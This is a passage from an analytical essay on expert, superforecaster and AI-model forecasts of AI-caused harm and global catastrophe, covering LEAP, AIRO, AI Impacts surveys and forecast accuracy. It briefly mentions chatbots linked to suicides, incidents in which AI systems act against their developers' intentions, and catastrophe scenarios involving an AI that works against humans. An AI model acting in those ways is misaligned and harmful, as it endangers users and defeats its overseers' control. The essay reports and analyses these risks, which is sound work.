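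Researchers treat military targeting in opposite ways. Hoffmann requires a direct link between an AI system's behaviour and the harm, and she counts targeting systems as "harm by design". Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, applied eight criteria to ten incidents to see which would trigger an international response. The targeting systems Lavender and the Gospel did not meet the second criterion. The researchers propose no military exemption of their own but defer to those in existing regulation, so these systems were excluded regardless of the number of deaths.

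Manifold would count a strike by AI-led military hardware only if its operators didn't intend it and a manually directed strike wouldn't have had the same result. SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the US federal government. Under either rule, armies could use AI to choose thousands of targets without any of the resulting strikes counting.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

Several families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI over suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. These deaths happened one at a time, in different places, and often among people already unwell.

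Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. The estimate doesn't show how many of these people ChatGPT harmed. They conclude that whether a harm would have happened without the chatbot can't be determined for a single conversation.

Researchers may not be able to answer the question with statistics either. About 700,000 people a year die by suicide worldwide. At that average rate, about 60,000 of the 700 million people who use leading AI systems each week would die by suicide every year even if chatbots had no effect. Fifty extra deaths would raise that total by less than 0.1%, far too little for researchers to detect. They would have to study individual cases, and many conversations are private.

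Even if chatbots have caused 50 deaths, someone would have to decide whether those deaths count as one event. Gomez and colleagues point out that SB 53 refers to a single incident and has no rule for adding incidents together. EU rules for banks do have one, which combines computer failures that share a root cause. Using a similar rule, the researchers grouped the chatbot cases and decided that they needed an international response. That decision depended on judgement as well as on the criteria, because they report that the group reached only the third of five severity levels in any one category of harm, and their rules normally require the fourth.

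Manifold's question is inconsistent about cumulative harm. It excludes cumulative damage from several incidents, but its examples of events that would count include a chatbot that convinces 100 people to kill themselves. Another Manifold question, *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?*, relies on others' conclusions about the cause, and either an official report or a credible article from a major news organisation can resolve it. This avoids a new investigation, but it makes the answer depend partly on what journalists and officials choose to look into.

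LEAP asked about "an AI-driven event", and the most natural reading of that phrase excludes separate suicides over several years. It is less clear whether a faulty update that made one chatbot dangerous for a week would count.

### How the interpretation changes the forecast

The panel's answers suggest that most forecasters didn't use the loosest interpretation. Anyone who counted the strike on Biari, or thought of MCAS as AI, would expect another such event within a few years and give a probability close to 100%. The median expert gave a probability of 62%, and only a one-in-four chance that the event, if it happens, will come by 2031.

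A minority could still have used a loose interpretation and raised the median. If one expert in five did so and gave the highest answers on the panel, the overall median of 62% would be the 62.5th percentile of the other experts' answers. On the Millennium Prize question, the 62.5th percentile was roughly 10 percentage points above the median. With a similar spread here, the experts who used a stricter interpretation would have a median of a little over 50%, and their estimate for 2035 would be about 26% instead of 31%. That estimate could be even lower, because the loose interpretation also makes early dates more likely.

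Under a strict interpretation, nobody may know for years whether the event has happened. Indonesian investigators took a year to publish their final report on the first 737 MAX crash. Ethiopia's report on the second took almost four years, and American and French investigators disputed parts of it. The investigations took this long even with flight recorders, a well-documented aircraft and an established procedure.

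Evidence about AI is often harder to get. Gomez and colleagues note that most early signs of an AI incident are visible only to the developer, which has the least incentive to report them. They discarded one of their ten incidents, an alleged plot in India to make the poison ricin, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. In the Harvard Gazette, Casper cites what may be the same case as an example of attackers consulting AI models. If a similar attack killed 50 people, whether LEAP's event had happened would depend on how this disagreement about AI's role was resolved.

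If investigators need two years to establish what caused an event, anyone checking the forecasts at the end of 2035 will have confirmed causes only for events that happened by the end of 2033. At the experts' average rate of 3.8% a year, there is about a one-in-four chance that an event will happen early enough for its cause to be confirmed.

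## Estimates for larger harms and for faster AI progress

LEAP's experts think AI is far less likely to cause a global catastrophe than a major harm event. LEAP defines a global catastrophe as the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an AI-caused catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Their median for a major harm event by 2050 was 62%.

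No disaster of the 20th century was deadly enough to meet the threshold, which today is more than 800 million deaths. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, and the influenza pandemic of 1918 probably killed between 1% and 5%.

The institute's summary gives no estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2035. If the yearly risk is steady from 2031 to 2050, the experts' answers imply a chance of about 0.7% by the end of 2035, compared with 31% for a major harm event. The summary also leaves out the superforecasters' answers on catastrophe, so it doesn't show whether they were more or less worried than the experts.

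### How quickly the probability falls

The number of deaths rises by a factor of about 16 million, from 50 to more than 800 million, but the estimated probability falls only by a factor of 31, from 62% to 2%.

Expected numbers of events are easier to compare than probabilities, because a probability can't exceed 100%. If events occur at a constant rate, a 62% chance of at least one event means 0.97 expected events and a 2% chance means 0.02, which is 48 times fewer. Going from 50 deaths to 800 million takes about seven tenfold increases. If each increase reduces the expected number of events by the same proportion, that reduction is about 40%.

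Wars become rarer much faster than that as they become deadlier. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, found in 2018 that the frequency of wars between states falls by about 70% with each tenfold increase in the minimum death toll. If AI-driven events followed the same pattern, a 62% chance of one that kills 50 people would imply only about a 0.015% chance of a global catastrophe by 2050, less than a hundredth of the experts' 2% estimate.

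The forecasters presumably imagine the catastrophe as a different kind of event from a blackout or a ferry accident. Killing a tenth of humanity would take something that spreads or is aimed at people everywhere, such as an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or an AI system that works against humans. Forecasting a catastrophe therefore depends on different questions from forecasting smaller accidents. Someone could expect frequent AI accidents but almost no risk of catastrophe, or expect safeguards to prevent most accidents until a very capable system defeats them.

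### Slow and rapid progress

The institute also asked for catastrophe forecasts under two of its scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The table compares the median expert's answers with the forecasts that assume neither scenario.

| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
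|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. The increase is probably smaller for the later years because the scenarios describe only the state of AI in 2030, and a world with slow progress until then could still develop very capable systems in the 2040s.

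The experts' answers fit together well if rapid progress has about a one-in-four chance and everything else counts as slow progress. The average for 2050 is then 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%, the same as the experts' forecast without a scenario. The same weights give 0.31% for 2030 and 4% for 2100, close to the experts' forecasts of 0.3% and 5%. This is a simplification, since LEAP also has a moderate scenario. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario as the best description of AI in 2030, which is close to one in four.

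In both scenarios, the yearly risk after 2050 is about half what it is between 2031 and 2050. In the rapid scenario, it falls from 0.2% to 0.1%. Many experts may think that a civilisation that gets through the first decades of very capable AI will have learned to manage it.

The experts also forecast the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause. With rapid AI progress, the median was 15% by 2100, of which AI accounts for 10 percentage points. The Forecasting Research Institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk in each person's forecast, and the median share was 67% in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. If AI's 2% in the slow scenario is 30% of the total, the total is a little under 7%. That leaves about 5% for all other causes in either scenario, so the experts seem to think faster AI progress adds a new danger without making the old ones much worse. But the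 estimates could also follow this pattern if forecasters counted AI-assisted pandemics as AI catastrophes, because the added pandemic risk would then be included in the AI estimate.

Faster AI progress also raised forecasts of authoritarianism, a harm that need not involve deaths. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, count as authoritarian in the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. When given no scenario for AI progress, the median expert and the median superforecaster expected that number to be about the same in 2040. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would join them, and a 5% chance that at least three would. Panelists with high forecasts argued that AI would improve tools for surveillance, censorship and repression.

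### Cybercrime losses

The effect of faster progress on cybercrime was much smaller. These are the median expert's forecasts of the losses that victims in each year will report to the FBI:

| Year | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | 24% |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | 43% |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | 52% |

Losses doubled between 2022 and 2025, and at that pace they would pass $85 billion in 2031. The median expert expected less than $85 billion in both scenarios, even the one with rapid AI progress, though in that scenario the experts put the chance of losses of $93 billion or more at one in four.

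That figure is close to LEAP's $100 billion damage threshold, but it is a yearly total, and the threshold applies to a single event. In 2024 the FBI received about 860,000 complaints reporting losses of $16.6 billion, or around $19,000 per complaint. At that average, $93 billion would represent nearly five million crimes by many unconnected criminals. Many panelists expected deception to drive the increase, through deepfakes, automated selection of victims and personalised messages. These methods help criminals defraud more people without creating one huge loss.

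The FBI's total could also stay low in a year with a major harm event. The FBI's ransomware figures leave out lost business and wages, which make up much of the cost when an attack shuts down a factory or a hospital. They also miss most losses outside the United States. An attack that disabled computers around the world could cause $100 billion in damage and add only a fraction of that to the total.

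### What faster progress would do to the 62%

The institute's summary doesn't break down the harm estimates by scenario, but the other results give an idea of how much the pace of AI progress might matter.

The table shows the effect if rapid AI progress made the yearly risk five times as high, or 52% higher, the same increase as for cybercrime losses in 2031. The increases apply to the yearly risk because five times the 62% probability would be more than 100%. The table assumes a one-in-four chance of rapid progress and sets the yearly risks so that the averages match the experts' 31% and 62%.

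| Effect of rapid progress on yearly risk | By 2035, slow | By 2035, rapid | By 2050, slow | By 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% higher | 28% | 40% | 58% | 73% |
| Five times as high | 19% | 66% | 50% | 97% |

The smaller effect seems more realistic, because many routes to a major harm event don't need AI that rivals the best humans. Cyberattacks are more sensitive to frontier progress, which could push the true effect above 52%. Someone who became certain of rapid progress might then raise the 2035 estimate from 31% to between 40% and 50%. The relative increase would be much larger for catastrophe.

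### The 2022 tournament

Superforecasters were less worried than experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the risk of global catastrophe and human extinction. They worked first alone and then in teams, where they tried to persuade one another. Nobody could score most of the long-term forecasts for decades, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting other forecasters' answers.

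The tournament used the same 10% threshold for a catastrophe as LEAP. The table shows the median forecasts for AI, with those of the tournament's AI specialists in the last column.

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.1% | 12% |
| Human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

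The experts' estimate for catastrophe by 2100 was almost six times the superforecasters', and their estimate for extinction was eight times as high. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. Superforecasters put the chance of nuclear weapons causing a catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, nearly twice their estimate for AI.

Much of the disagreement was about how capable AI would become. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070, their median forecast of extinction more than quadrupled, to 1%. That increase is close to the fivefold difference between the slow and rapid scenarios in LEAP.

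Estimates of very small probabilities also depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. In a related study, the public's median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% with one version of the question, but 1 in 15 million with another that asked for odds and gave examples of other unlikely events. The experts and superforecasters had more practice with probabilities, but a difference such as that between 0.08% and 0.3% still may not mean much. This problem affects the 62% estimate for a major harm event less, because people find it easier to judge whether something is more likely than not.

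### Why superforecasters were higher on the smaller event

The superforecasters' higher median on the harm question, 70% against the experts' 62%, may be partly due to chance. If as many people answered as in Wave 2, and opinions were as divided as on the Millennium Prize question, the gap between the medians would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so an 8-point gap could easily appear between two groups that agreed. But even equal medians would be a big change from 2022, when the experts' estimates of catastrophe were several times higher than the superforecasters'.

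One reason is that LEAP and the tournament surveyed different experts. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. LEAP's experts are a broader group, and weighting limits that movement's influence on their answers. They gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, well below the 5% that the tournament's AI experts gave. LEAP's superforecasters may have given a similar figure, in which case the earlier gap between experts and superforecasters has closed for catastrophes as well.

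The size of the event probably also affects which group gives the higher estimate. Superforecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened, and then adjust for what is new. Accidents that kill 50 people happen many times a year, so superforecasters only need to estimate how often AI will be responsible. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity has no modern precedent, and a forecaster who starts from zero will need a very good argument to reach 5%. The same method can therefore lead superforecasters to give a higher estimate than experts for the smaller event and a lower one for the larger.

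Expecting slower progress would have a similar effect. Someone who used the experts' scenario forecasts but gave rapid progress a 5% chance instead of 25% would put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1.2% instead of 2%, a fall of 40%. If rapid progress raises the yearly risk of a major harm event by 52%, the same person's estimate for that event would fall only from 62% to 59%.

Evidence is mixed on whether superforecasters expect slower AI progress than experts do. *How fast is AI going to develop?* (Klement) summarises a 2026 study by economist Ezra Karger and colleagues in which 38 superforecasters leaned towards slower scenarios than AI specialists did. In Wave 8 of LEAP, however, superforecasters expected AI to master eight-hour software tasks two years sooner than the experts did. They may have moved their forecasts earlier after several surprises. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost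 everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions with 18 months of AI progress and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated that progress most.

Base rates seem to best explain the superforecasters' higher estimate for the smaller event, because slower expected progress could only keep them from falling far below the experts, not put them above. Asking both groups about a series of thresholds, such as 50, 5,000 and 5 million deaths, would test this. If base rates are the reason, the superforecasters' estimates should fall faster than the experts' as the number of deaths rises.

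### AI Impacts' surveys of researchers

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. Its results are probably the most widely quoted estimates of extreme risk, but they measure something different from LEAP's catastrophe forecasts.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. The survey asked about half of them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

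This matches the LEAP experts' 5% for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, but the two questions overlap only partly. AI Impacts' question had no deadline and included a future in which humans survive but permanently lose control over their affairs, which LEAP's question would exclude. A disaster that killed a billion people, and from which the rest recovered, would count only under LEAP's question.

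AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median for extinction or disempowerment doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, adds that 51% of respondents gave at least 10% when AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, so the combined median only just reaches 10%. When many people choose round numbers such as 5% or 10%, a small change in opinion can move the median from one to the other. The mean suggests that researchers became a little more worried, rather than twice as worried.

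The researchers also expected faster progress than before. Portfolio reports that the median forecast for when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than humans moved from 2047 to 2042 between the two surveys. Someone who expects such machines sooner might well see more danger. The answers were collected too early to show how researchers reacted to the AI models of 2025 and 2026.

The survey's questions about less extreme harms asked for levels of concern rather than probabilities. Looking 30 years ahead, 83% of researchers thought AI's role in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The share was 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion, around 70% for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 46% for powerful AI systems with badly chosen goals. The scenario involving dangerous groups is the closest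 of these to LEAP's harm question. A researcher can be extremely concerned about an engineered virus while thinking it unlikely, so these shares can't confirm or contradict the 62%.

About 10% of the 19,874 people AI Impacts invited responded, and Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented. Who answers can affect the results a lot. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, when Harvard researchers asked people attending a public event on existential risk from AI a slightly altered version of the extinction question, the mean answer before the event was 50.5%. Inviting everyone who published at the same conferences should produce much less bias, but the 90% who didn't respond could still skew the results. In another study Portfolio cites, only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their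 main concern. This is compatible with a median answer of 10% to the extinction question, because people often worry most about problems they already see.

Some prominent individuals give higher numbers than any of these medians. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. This is more than ten times the 0.7% that LEAP's experts imply for the much less deadly catastrophe by 2035. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's odds to a coin toss. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, he was one of a dozen people interviewed by the non-profit Palisade Research, which found them through its own contacts and acknowledges that they aren't representative. These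 individual estimates are not evidence that most well-informed people hold similar views.

### Forecasts by AI models

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the risk dashboard launched in September, collects new forecasts from AI models every week. Each model chooses its own web searches and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. At launch the four models were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. The institute picks them by their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, and reports the median of their forecasts.

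On 10 September, the models' forecasts were higher than those of LEAP's experts for every date:

| Global catastrophe | AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

Nearly all of the disagreement for 2050 is about AI. Subtracting the risk from AI leaves 2.5% for other causes in AIRO and 2.2% in LEAP. LEAP's experts answered before the summer's agent incidents and the models answered after, which could explain some of the difference. The questions were also similar but not identical. AIRO counts a catastrophe if AI was its proximate cause.

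The models' answers also varied. For 2050 they ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of the four answers was 6%, so the middle two averaged 6%. Neither could be above 7.5%, so both were at least 4.5%. Three of the models were therefore fairly close together, between 4.5% and 7.5%, and the Opus 5 figure was much lower.

With so few models, the median can change quickly. In October, Harford reported a figure of less than 5% for 2050, down from 6% a few weeks earlier, although the chance of a catastrophe from any cause was still 8.5%. A change in one or two models' answers could cause that drop without any important news about AI. The models' forecasts also aren't independent of human ones, because the models search the web and may read LEAP's results or well-known researchers' estimates before answering.

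AIRO also tests how faster progress would change its forecasts. Each model predicts the top score on the Epoch index six months ahead, then forecasts the risk again on the assumption that the score reaches the upper quartile of its prediction. This raised the forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. In LEAP, the rapid scenario more than tripled the experts' forecast of 0.3% for the same date, but that scenario describes a much larger advance than six months of upper-quartile progress. The models may also handle conditional questions poorly. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. It also reports that experts thought the AI forecasters were still behind the best superforecasters.

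For smaller harms, AIRO tracks human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and incidents in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions. The institute's launch announcement gives only some of the forecasts, and the figures for these incidents are on the dashboard instead. Unlike LEAP's harm question, AIRO adds up harm over time. It also uses different thresholds. Harford describes AIRO's lowest level as the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds, which is 20 times LEAP's threshold for deaths but a small fraction of LEAP's threshold for damage.

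Harford sees an advantage in forecasting smaller losses, because people can observe them and they may be informative about larger ones. People could also check these forecasts sooner, and a model that predicts cyber losses badly in 2027 deserves less trust in its forecasts for 2050. Good predictions would be weaker evidence in a model's favor. If a global catastrophe would have different causes from everyday accidents, as the experts' 2% suggests, a model could forecast cyber losses accurately for years and still be wrong about the risk of an engineered pandemic.

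## How far these forecasts can be trusted

The 2022 tournament is the best test so far of forecasters like LEAP's, because it included short-range questions as well as estimates of catastrophe. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could be due to chance.

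### Short-range accuracy

AI progress surprised experts, and superforecasters even more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI went on to achieve.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
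| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

All four results came from better language models, so these are closer to one miss than four. But forecasters had made the same mistake before. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes two contests on AI test scores run by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor. Professional superforecasters underestimated progress in the 2021 contest, and forecasters did so again in a follow-up for 2023. AI experts underestimated it even more, the reverse of the tournament result, so neither group has been consistently better at predicting AI.

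Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules: assume that nothing will change, or extend the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the medians didn't beat extending the trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, for which such rules work well. On the harm question, assuming no change means predicting no event. If the experts' estimate of 3.9% a year is right, that prediction will be correct in about 96 years out of 100, so a few years without an event can't show whether the panel's forecasts are accurate.

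The tournament's questions resolved within three years, but the harm question runs for 24. Evidence on the accuracy of such long forecasts is scarce. Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, some of which looked 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. It is hard to know whether AI accidents are more like the spread of nuclear weapons or changes to borders.

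### LEAP's record so far

LEAP's panelists have underestimated AI too. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems, so the jump was less dramatic than it looks in percentages.

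A second forecast looked out of date almost as quickly. In Wave 8, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. With more than seven months of the year left, the forecast looked too low.

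Panelists have been revising their views in the direction that would correct these underestimates. Wave 8 repeated a question about AI's importance in 2040 on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Most people changed their answers little, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a full level. Wave 9 began eight days after Wave 8 ended, so its estimates of harm probably include some correction for earlier underestimates.

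Other forecasters have done better on capabilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for 2025 were almost exactly right on two of five tests, including one of very hard mathematics, and too high on a test of software engineering. Their largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where they expected a score of 62% and the best model reached 82%.

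The same survey asked forecasters whether OpenAI's official ratings of the danger from its models would rise. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score for those forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, but they show that forecasters can predict test results well and still struggle to predict the risks that follow from them.

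### From capability to harm

Someone who underestimates what AI can do may still overestimate the harm it will cause, because harm also depends on where people use AI, what safeguards they add and how well defenders use the same tools.

The tournament participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. Superforecasters also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. These technologies need factories, equipment and paying customers, and AI in power stations and railways faces some of the same obstacles. Forecasters may therefore underestimate how quickly AI models will improve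 on tests and overestimate how quickly industries will put them to use.

This argument is weakest for cyberattacks, since attackers don't have to wait for an industry to adopt AI. The Cybench result is therefore more worrying than an error of the same size in mathematics.

Even where faster progress raises the risk, it may raise the 2035 estimate only modestly. In the earlier example where slow adoption makes the yearly risk rise steadily from zero in mid-2026, the chance of a major harm event by the end of 2035 was 14%. If everything in that example happened two years sooner, the chance would be 19%. If most of the risk comes from systems already in use, faster progress would hardly change the estimate.

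The Forecasting Research Institute found no meaningful correlation in the tournament data between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about long-term risks. Their accuracy therefore doesn't help in choosing between higher and lower estimates of those risks. The beliefs concerned catastrophes by 2100, and nobody has run the same check for an event on the scale of LEAP's harm question.

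### Narayanan and Kapoor's objections

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that probabilities of human extinction from AI are "feelings dressed up as numbers" and that governments shouldn't base policy on them. To persuade a sceptic, a forecaster needs comparable past events, a tested theory or a record of getting similar predictions right. They think forecasts of extinction have none of these.

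They still think people can usefully predict AI's technical milestones and economic effects. Narayanan advises LEAP and considers it extremely valuable, and he co-wrote Murphy and colleagues' paper on the survey.

An insurer can estimate the chance that a driver will crash by looking at similar drivers in the same city, a group that forecasters call a reference class. For human extinction, people have tried using the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, but neither helps much in estimating the chance of losing control of a superintelligent machine. The 50-death question has far better comparisons, such as air crashes, fires, blackouts and software failures.

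These comparisons show only how often disasters happen, not how many AI will cause. The earlier calculation assumed that AI causes one in 1,000 deadly accidents, which gave a 39% chance by the end of 2050. The chance rises to 81% if AI causes one in 300, and falls to 15% if it causes one in 3,000. There is little evidence for choosing between these shares, so forecasters who agree about past accidents can still disagree widely about AI.

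Narayanan and Kapoor use asteroid impacts as an example of a risk that scientists can calculate from theory. Astronomers have records of thousands of small impacts and know how size relates to frequency, so they can estimate how often a huge one will occur. A forecaster could try something similar with AI accidents. Suppose that accidents killing at least five people happen once a decade, and that their frequency falls by 70% with each tenfold increase in deaths, as Clauset found for wars. Accidents killing at least 50 would then happen about once every 33 years, which gives a 52% chance of one by the end of 2050.

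That calculation extends the data by one factor of ten, compared with about eight factors of ten for a global catastrophe. However, the rate of AI accidents, unlike the rate of asteroid impacts, can rise when companies release new products and fall when governments pass laws. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that AI risk depends on unpredictable technology and politics therefore applies to the harm question as well, and there is no tested theory for predicting how fast the accident rate will change.

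A forecaster could exaggerate tiny risks for a lifetime without her scores revealing it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives an answer below 1%. They calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scores higher under a logarithmic scoring rule, and a trillion under the Brier score.

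Errors in the middle of the probability scale show up much sooner. If each event in a set has a 40% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 40% while another says 62%, the first has about a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score after 50 independent events. There probably won't be 50 major AI disasters to test forecasts against, but there could be enough smaller accidents. Metaculus's question about AI malfunctions, which has a lower threshold for damage, will have an answer by 2032.

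The harm question will provide only one result, which won't be enough to show with much confidence whose forecast was better. Suppose someone starts out thinking the experts' estimate of 31% by 2035 and the public's estimate of 18% are equally likely to be the better one. (The 18% is inferred from the public's answer by assuming the public shares the experts' view of timing.) If no event has happened by 2035, the probability that the public's estimate is better rises only to 54%, and if one has happened, the probability that the experts' estimate is better rises to 63%.

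*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities because they let people track who makes accurate predictions about AI. This defence works better for the harm forecast than for extinction forecasts, for the reasons just given.

A harder problem, raised by a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, is that forecasts of AI risk include people's reactions to the risk. If governments act because of a 62% forecast and no disaster follows, the forecast will look wrong even if the danger was real. Policymakers deciding whether to act would also want to know the probability of disaster if nobody does anything new, which LEAP's question doesn't cover.

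Narayanan and Kapoor also want forecasters to explain the evidence behind their numbers. LEAP collects written reasons from its panelists, but for the harm question, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives only a ranking of possible routes to harm. Readers therefore can't tell whether the median expert counted past accidents, extrapolated from recent cyberattacks or relied on intuition.

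### The dispute over the scenario question

LEAP's launch paper originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario. But the survey had asked panelists to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for AI progress, so the 23% was a predicted share of panelists rather than the probability of the scenario.

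In a November 2025 post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard criticised the question and compared it to an election. A candidate who is forecast to win 55% of the vote could easily have an 80% or 90% chance of winning, rather than a 55% chance.

titotal worked out how far the two numbers can diverge. For example, a panelist might give rapid progress a 25% chance. If it happens, she expects 80% of the panel to say so, and if it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose the rapid scenario anyway. The average share she expects is 35% (0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20%), which is also her best answer under the squared-error scoring that the institute used. Reporting it as a probability would overstate her belief by 10 percentage points. The numbers match only if she expects the panel to be unanimous and right.

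Few people would do this calculation in the middle of a long survey, and titotal reports that at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. The 23% may therefore combine answers based on different readings of the question.

Researchers can't score a forecast unless someone decides whether it came true, and "rapid progress" is a matter of opinion. The institute therefore asked about the panel's future votes, which researchers can count. titotal accepted this reason but thought the survey should also have asked for the plain probability.

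Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario was ambitious. It included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, and panelists had no option for less progress, which may have pulled their answers upwards. A LEAP author replied that the slow scenario was meant to include anything slower, since the survey asked panelists to choose the best match. Some panelists had apparently complained of the opposite, that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

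By 2 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute had corrected its paper and launch post to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

This fault doesn't affect the 62%, because respondents to the harm question directly estimated the probability of an event. But it weakens the case that experts give rapid progress a one-in-four chance, an assumption that fits their catastrophe forecasts well.

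A milder version of the problem could arise if a panel of judges has to decide whether AI drove an event. Suppose the judges are right 90% of the time, whether or not AI drove it. A forecaster who believes a major harm event has a 62% chance of happening should then predict a 60% chance that the judges will say one happened (0.62 × 0.9 + 0.38 × 0.1). The same error rate can distort forecasts of unlikely events much more. If an event had a true chance of 2%, the forecast would rise to 12%.

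### The answer format

The format in which people give their answers distorts estimates of small probabilities most. Bouchard notes that switching from percentages to odds lowered the public's median estimate of the chance of human extinction from 5% to 1 in 15 million. The examples shown with the odds version included the chance of being struck by lightning.

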